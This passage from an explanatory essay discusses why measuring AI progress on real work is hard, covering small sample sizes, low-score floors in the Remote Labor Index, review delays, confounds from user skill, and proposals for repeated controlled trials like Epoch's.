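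A jump may also matter only for difficult tasks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), he recommends Fable 5.2 for work that is hard, complex or long. If he is right, a survey of typical users could find almost no improvement, while a research group with harder problems noticed a large one.

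### The case against relying on real-work measures

Studies of real work avoid some of the faults of benchmarks, but they are usually small. Suppose the difference between two models' scores in a trial like Epoch's varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 11 tasks, the 95% margin on the average difference would be about 13 points, so a ten-point improvement could easily go unnoticed. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an even narrower test, based on a single research problem. Models had to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. Repeating the test on a hundred problems would be very expensive.

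A strict standard can also hide progress when scores are low, just as saturation hides it when they are high. In an early result from the Remote Labor Index, a test built from 240 paid freelance projects, Scale AI found that the best agent could automate six of them, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991. A much better agent might have come close to an acceptable result on dozens more projects and still scored 2.5%.

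Human reviews also take time. By the time METR published its study of maintainers in March 2026, Anthropic had released two newer Opus models that the study didn't cover. The delay is much shorter once the tasks and rubrics exist. Epoch published its results for Fable 5.2 eight days after the model's release.

A model's contribution is harder to separate from everything else that changes in a workplace. The rise in disclosed software flaws after Mythos Preview, for example, coincided with much higher spending on finding them. Users also differ in skill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, so it is most useful to people who can set up the work to avoid this. Two firms could therefore get very different results from the same model. A firm's results would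 also improve without a new model if its staff learned to use the current one better.

Controlled trials such as Epoch's remove much of this confusion by giving every model the same instructions and no human help, though they don't show what a skilled user could achieve. Repeating these trials would also help. Before the October trial, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. In his article for Epoch AI, he proposed regularly testing models on work that people actually do. To measure a trend, evaluators would have to keep the same tasks and standards in every round, including tasks that models have already mastered.
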